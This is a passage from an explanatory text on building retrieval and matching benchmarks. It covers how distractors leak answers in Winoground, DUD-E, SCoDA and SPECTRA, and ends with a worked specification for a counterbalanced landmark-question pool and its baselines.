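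Finding such pairs can also distort the test. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, examined all 400 pools and judged that only 171 directly test whether a model understands how the words combine. Others had awkward captions, unusual photographs, details too small to see, or captions that fitted both photographs.

Diwan and colleagues also merged the pools into one collection of 800 photographs and 800 captions. CLIP's Recall@1 for finding the photograph that matched a caption was 32.9 percent, and its Recall@2 was 54.4 percent. A model can succeed at Recall@2 without telling the paired photographs apart, because it can return both. Similarly, if each topic has ten candidates, a model can pass Recall@10 by matching the topic alone, so Recall@1 is more informative for such pools.

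### Matching distractors on known properties

When counterbalancing is impractical, builders often match the distractors to the correct items on properties that might give the answer away. Virtual drug screening has used this approach the longest. In this field, the query is a protein, and a program must rank molecules that bind to it (actives) above molecules that don't (decoys).

The Directory of Useful Decoys (DUD), published in 2006, covered 40 proteins. Its builders chose 33 decoys for each active, matched to it on molecular weight, solubility in fat relative to water, and numbers of rotatable bonds, hydrogen-bond donors, and hydrogen-bond acceptors. According to *Decoys Selection in Benchmarking Datasets* (2018), critics then pointed out that the matching ignored electric charge and that some decoys were binders.

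*Directory of Useful Decoys, Enhanced (DUD-E)* describes the 2012 successor, which addressed both problems and matched net charge as well. Nobody had tested the decoys in a laboratory, but keeping only those least similar in structure to the actives reduced the risk of false negatives. According to DUD-E's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the cutoff keeps the most dissimilar 25 percent, and the collection has 22,886 actives for 102 proteins, with 50 decoys per active.

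Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, found that neural networks could succeed on DUD-E without any information about the protein. Their networks received a three-dimensional model of each molecule in the protein's binding site. They trained one network per protein on half its actives and 500 decoys, then tested it on the other half and 500 more decoys. The average AUC was 0.98. It was still 0.98 when they replaced every protein with a single dummy atom and retrained the networks, and the two AUCs for each protein differed by an average of only 0.001.

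A network trained for one protein can learn what that protein's binders look like, so these networks were not fully query-blind. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained networks on ten proteins together and tested them on the other 92. The average AUC was 0.80 whether or not the networks received the protein as input. Even without it, they appeared to outperform AutoDock Vina, which estimates how well a molecule fits a protein's binding site and averaged 0.725 over all 102 proteins.

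To find the source of the cue, Chen and colleagues replaced the decoys with molecules that bind to the other 101 proteins. They then retested the networks that they had trained on one protein's molecules, without the protein structure. The table shows average AUC:

| Tested on | DUD-E decoys | Other proteins' binders as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| The same protein | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| A protein with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
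| A protein with a different function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

The drop from 0.618 to exactly chance in the last row is good evidence that the networks had learned to recognise DUD-E's decoys. The 0.927 in the first row is consistent with the proof for counterbalanced pools, because each protein has its own network there, so the choice of network identifies the query protein. Binders of one protein tend to resemble one another. Recognising that resemblance can help chemists find variants of known drugs, but it isn't evidence that a network has learned how molecules bind to proteins.

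The replacement decoys are nearly, but not fully, counterbalanced. For each protein, Chen and colleagues took up to 50 binders from each of the other proteins, choosing those with the strongest predicted binding. Molecules that appear to fit almost any protein would therefore be decoys more often than the rest, and a network trained on these sets might learn to reject them. The tested networks could not have learned this cue because they had trained only on the original decoys.

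The likelihood ratio for construction artefacts shows why matching was not enough. If m stands for a molecule's matched properties and r for everything else about it, the ratio splits into two factors:

P₊(c)/P₋(c) = [P₊(m)/P₋(m)] × [P₊(r | m)/P₋(r | m)]

Perfect matching makes the first factor 1 and leaves the second unchanged. In DUD-E, the second factor includes structure, and keeping only dissimilar decoys pushed it further from 1. A simple method that labelled each molecule by its nearest neighbours in structure had an AUC above 0.90 for 97 of the 102 proteins.

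Closer matching doesn't remove this conflict. *Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* (2021) introduced a neural network that generates decoys with better-matched properties. Their average structural similarity to the actives was 0.26, against 0.25 for DUD-E's own decoys. This suggests no added risk of false negatives, but the decoys also remained about as different from the actives in structure. DUDE-Z, a later version of DUD-E, matches charge exactly. *Integrating Machine Learning-Based Pose Sampling with Established Scoring Functions for Virtual Screening* (2025) explains that it still excludes any decoy whose similarity to an active exceeds 0.35.

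The 2022 review *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning* relays advice to test models that see only the molecule or only the protein, and the view that DUD-E can still serve as an independent test set. That view is reasonable for a method like AutoDock Vina, which was not fitted to these decoys, but a network trained on decoys chosen by a similar rule could have learned a shortcut that also works on DUD-E.

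### Distractors on the query's topic and on the answer's

Newer benchmarks choose distractors to counter particular cues. In cross-field paper retrieval, the correct paper is never on the query's topic. If all the distractors were on that topic, a model could succeed just by avoiding it. Jung and colleagues therefore use three groups of 50 distractors. Papers in the first group share a topic with the paper that posed the problem, papers in the second share a topic only with the correct paper, and papers in the third share a topic with neither.

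A rule that discards everything on the query's topic leaves 101 candidates, so its Recall@10 is about 10 percent, compared with 7 percent by chance. The best of the 11 existing retrievers reached 26 percent. After training on similar examples, one retriever reached 70 percent, and a language model that reranked the candidates reached 81 percent. Avoiding the query's topic therefore explains little of the best results.

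The second group makes the correct paper less likely to be the odd one out, but it may also make it the paper that shares a topic with the most other candidates. Each paper can have up to three topics. Suppose the correct paper has two, and 25 distractors share each of them. The correct paper then shares a topic with 50 candidates, while each of those distractors shares one with only 25 (the correct paper and 24 others). If the first group splits between two topics in the same way, each of its papers shares a topic with only 24 others. A model could then find the answer without the query by picking the candidate that shares a topic with the most others. If all 50 distractors shared the same single topic with the correct paper, they would tie with it and this shortcut would fail.

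Jung and colleagues' main experiments don't include a query-blind baseline, which could measure this cue and show whether training teaches retrievers to recognise the kind of paper whose ideas other fields borrow, regardless of the query. Some of what the retrievers learned probably involves the query, because training also improved their results on two benchmarks with different kinds of correct items, one of analogous stories and one of questions that require reasoning.

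### Balancing options and controlling vocabulary

Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, aimed at construction artefacts in their image–text benchmark, SCoDA. One part of it asks a model to choose between a correct caption and four distractors, each made by replacing an object, attribute or relation. The researchers first discarded replacements that made a caption much more or less probable under two language models. They then removed questions until three text-only models scored close to the 20 percent expected by chance: Vera, a grammar model and GPT-2. The table shows the results for two types of caption:

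| Caption contains | Replaced | Questions kept | Vera, before → after | Grammar model, before → after | GPT-2, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and attributes | Object | 25% | 21% → 20% | 8% → 18% | 13% → 14% |
| Objects and attributes | Attribute | 64% | 24% → 20% | 14% → 19% | 24% → 20% |
| Objects and relations | Object | 43% | 29% → 19% | 12% → 18% | 14% → 18% |
| Objects and relations | Relation | 55% | 36% → 20% | 17% → 20% | 28% → 20% |

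About half of the questions in the whole set survived. GPT-2's 14 percent in the first row is still a weak cue, since rejecting its top choice and guessing among the other four captions gives the right answer 21.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. As with SugarCrepe, a model trained on the questions might find patterns that these three miss.

The balancing also leaves a cluster cue, because Vera, the grammar model and GPT-2 score one caption at a time. Whenever the four replacements affect at least two different details, the correct caption is the one most similar to the other four. Builders should therefore make all four replacements change the same detail. The cue can't have affected Gandhi and colleagues' results, because all 15 of their models scored each caption separately.

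Liang (2026), in *SPECTRA*, controlled the distractors most tightly by generating the whole collection. A program generated documents of artificial words on 32 topics and labeled a document highly relevant if it was on the query's topic and contained several of the query's words. Liang then mixed in vocabulary from unrelated topics. As the share of unrelated vocabulary rose from 2 to 36 percent in a collection of 20,000 documents, BM25's NDCG@10 fell from 0.999 to 0.434.

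In SPECTRA, the same program writes every document and applies a fixed rule for relevance, so differences in source can't reveal the answers and unlabelled matches are not a problem. The added vocabulary also makes simple word matching less reliable. But relevance consists of topic and shared words, so coarse matching is the intended solution. SPECTRA can therefore show how well a search engine handles misleading words, but not whether a retriever understands a question. Liang recommends such collections only as a supplement to human judgments.

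### A specification for one pool

A benchmark builder can combine counterbalancing with distractors that share either the query's topic or the kind of information it asks for. Suppose the builder wants to test whether retrievers can find the passage that answers a question about a landmark.

The builder chooses ten landmarks and ten kinds of fact, such as opening date, height and architect, and compiles a table of the 100 answers. One group of writers turns each answer into a passage. Another group writes a question for each answer without seeing the passages, so that the questions don't copy their wording. The candidate pool for every question contains all 100 passages, shuffled anew each time.

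Every passage has about the same length and format, names its landmark once and gives one of the ten facts. The proof doesn't depend on this matching, but without it, a model's general preference for long passages could hide its ability to match content.

Each question has 18 closely related distractors, nine about the same landmark and nine with the same kind of fact. People check all 1,800 of these question-distractor pairs, plus a random sample of 2,500 from the other 8,100, for distractors that also answer the question. If they find none in the sample, the builder can be 95 percent confident that the false-negative rate among those 8,100 pairs is below about 0.12 percent. At that rate, a perfect model's Recall@1 would still be about 95 percent. When a passage turns out to answer a second question, the builder rewrites it for all 100 pools, because removing it from only one would break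 the counterbalancing.

**Baselines.** The builder runs query-blind models as released, then trains them on other sets of landmarks and tests them again. Both versions should average exactly 1 percent, and any other result means that something in the presentation reveals the answer. The builder also tests one baseline that sees only the landmark's name and another that sees only the question with the name removed. Each should score no more than 10 percent. If training raises the one without the name above that, the remaining words must help identify the landmark. BM25 shows what score is possible from shared words alone, since a model could pass by matching "Eiffel" and "opened". Where a builder can't counterbalance the pool, the trained baselines matter more, because a query-blind model's score has no proven limit.

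The builder reports Recall@1 against each kind of related distractor and against the full pool. The table shows the expected scores for several idealised strategies. For the last row, each related distractor has a 5 percent chance of outranking the correct item, and every other distractor has a 0.1 percent chance.

| Strategy | Same landmark, 10 candidates | Same kind of fact, 10 candidates | All 100 candidates |
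|---|---|---|---|
| Match content perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ignore the query | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Match only the landmark | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Match only the kind of fact | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Match content imperfectly | 63% | 63% | 37% |

Matching the landmark and then picking the most central passage gives the same scores as matching only the landmark. A full benchmark would need many such sets of 100. Because the questions in a set share passages, one badly written passage can affect all 100 results. The builder should therefore calculate uncertainty by resampling whole sets instead of single questions.
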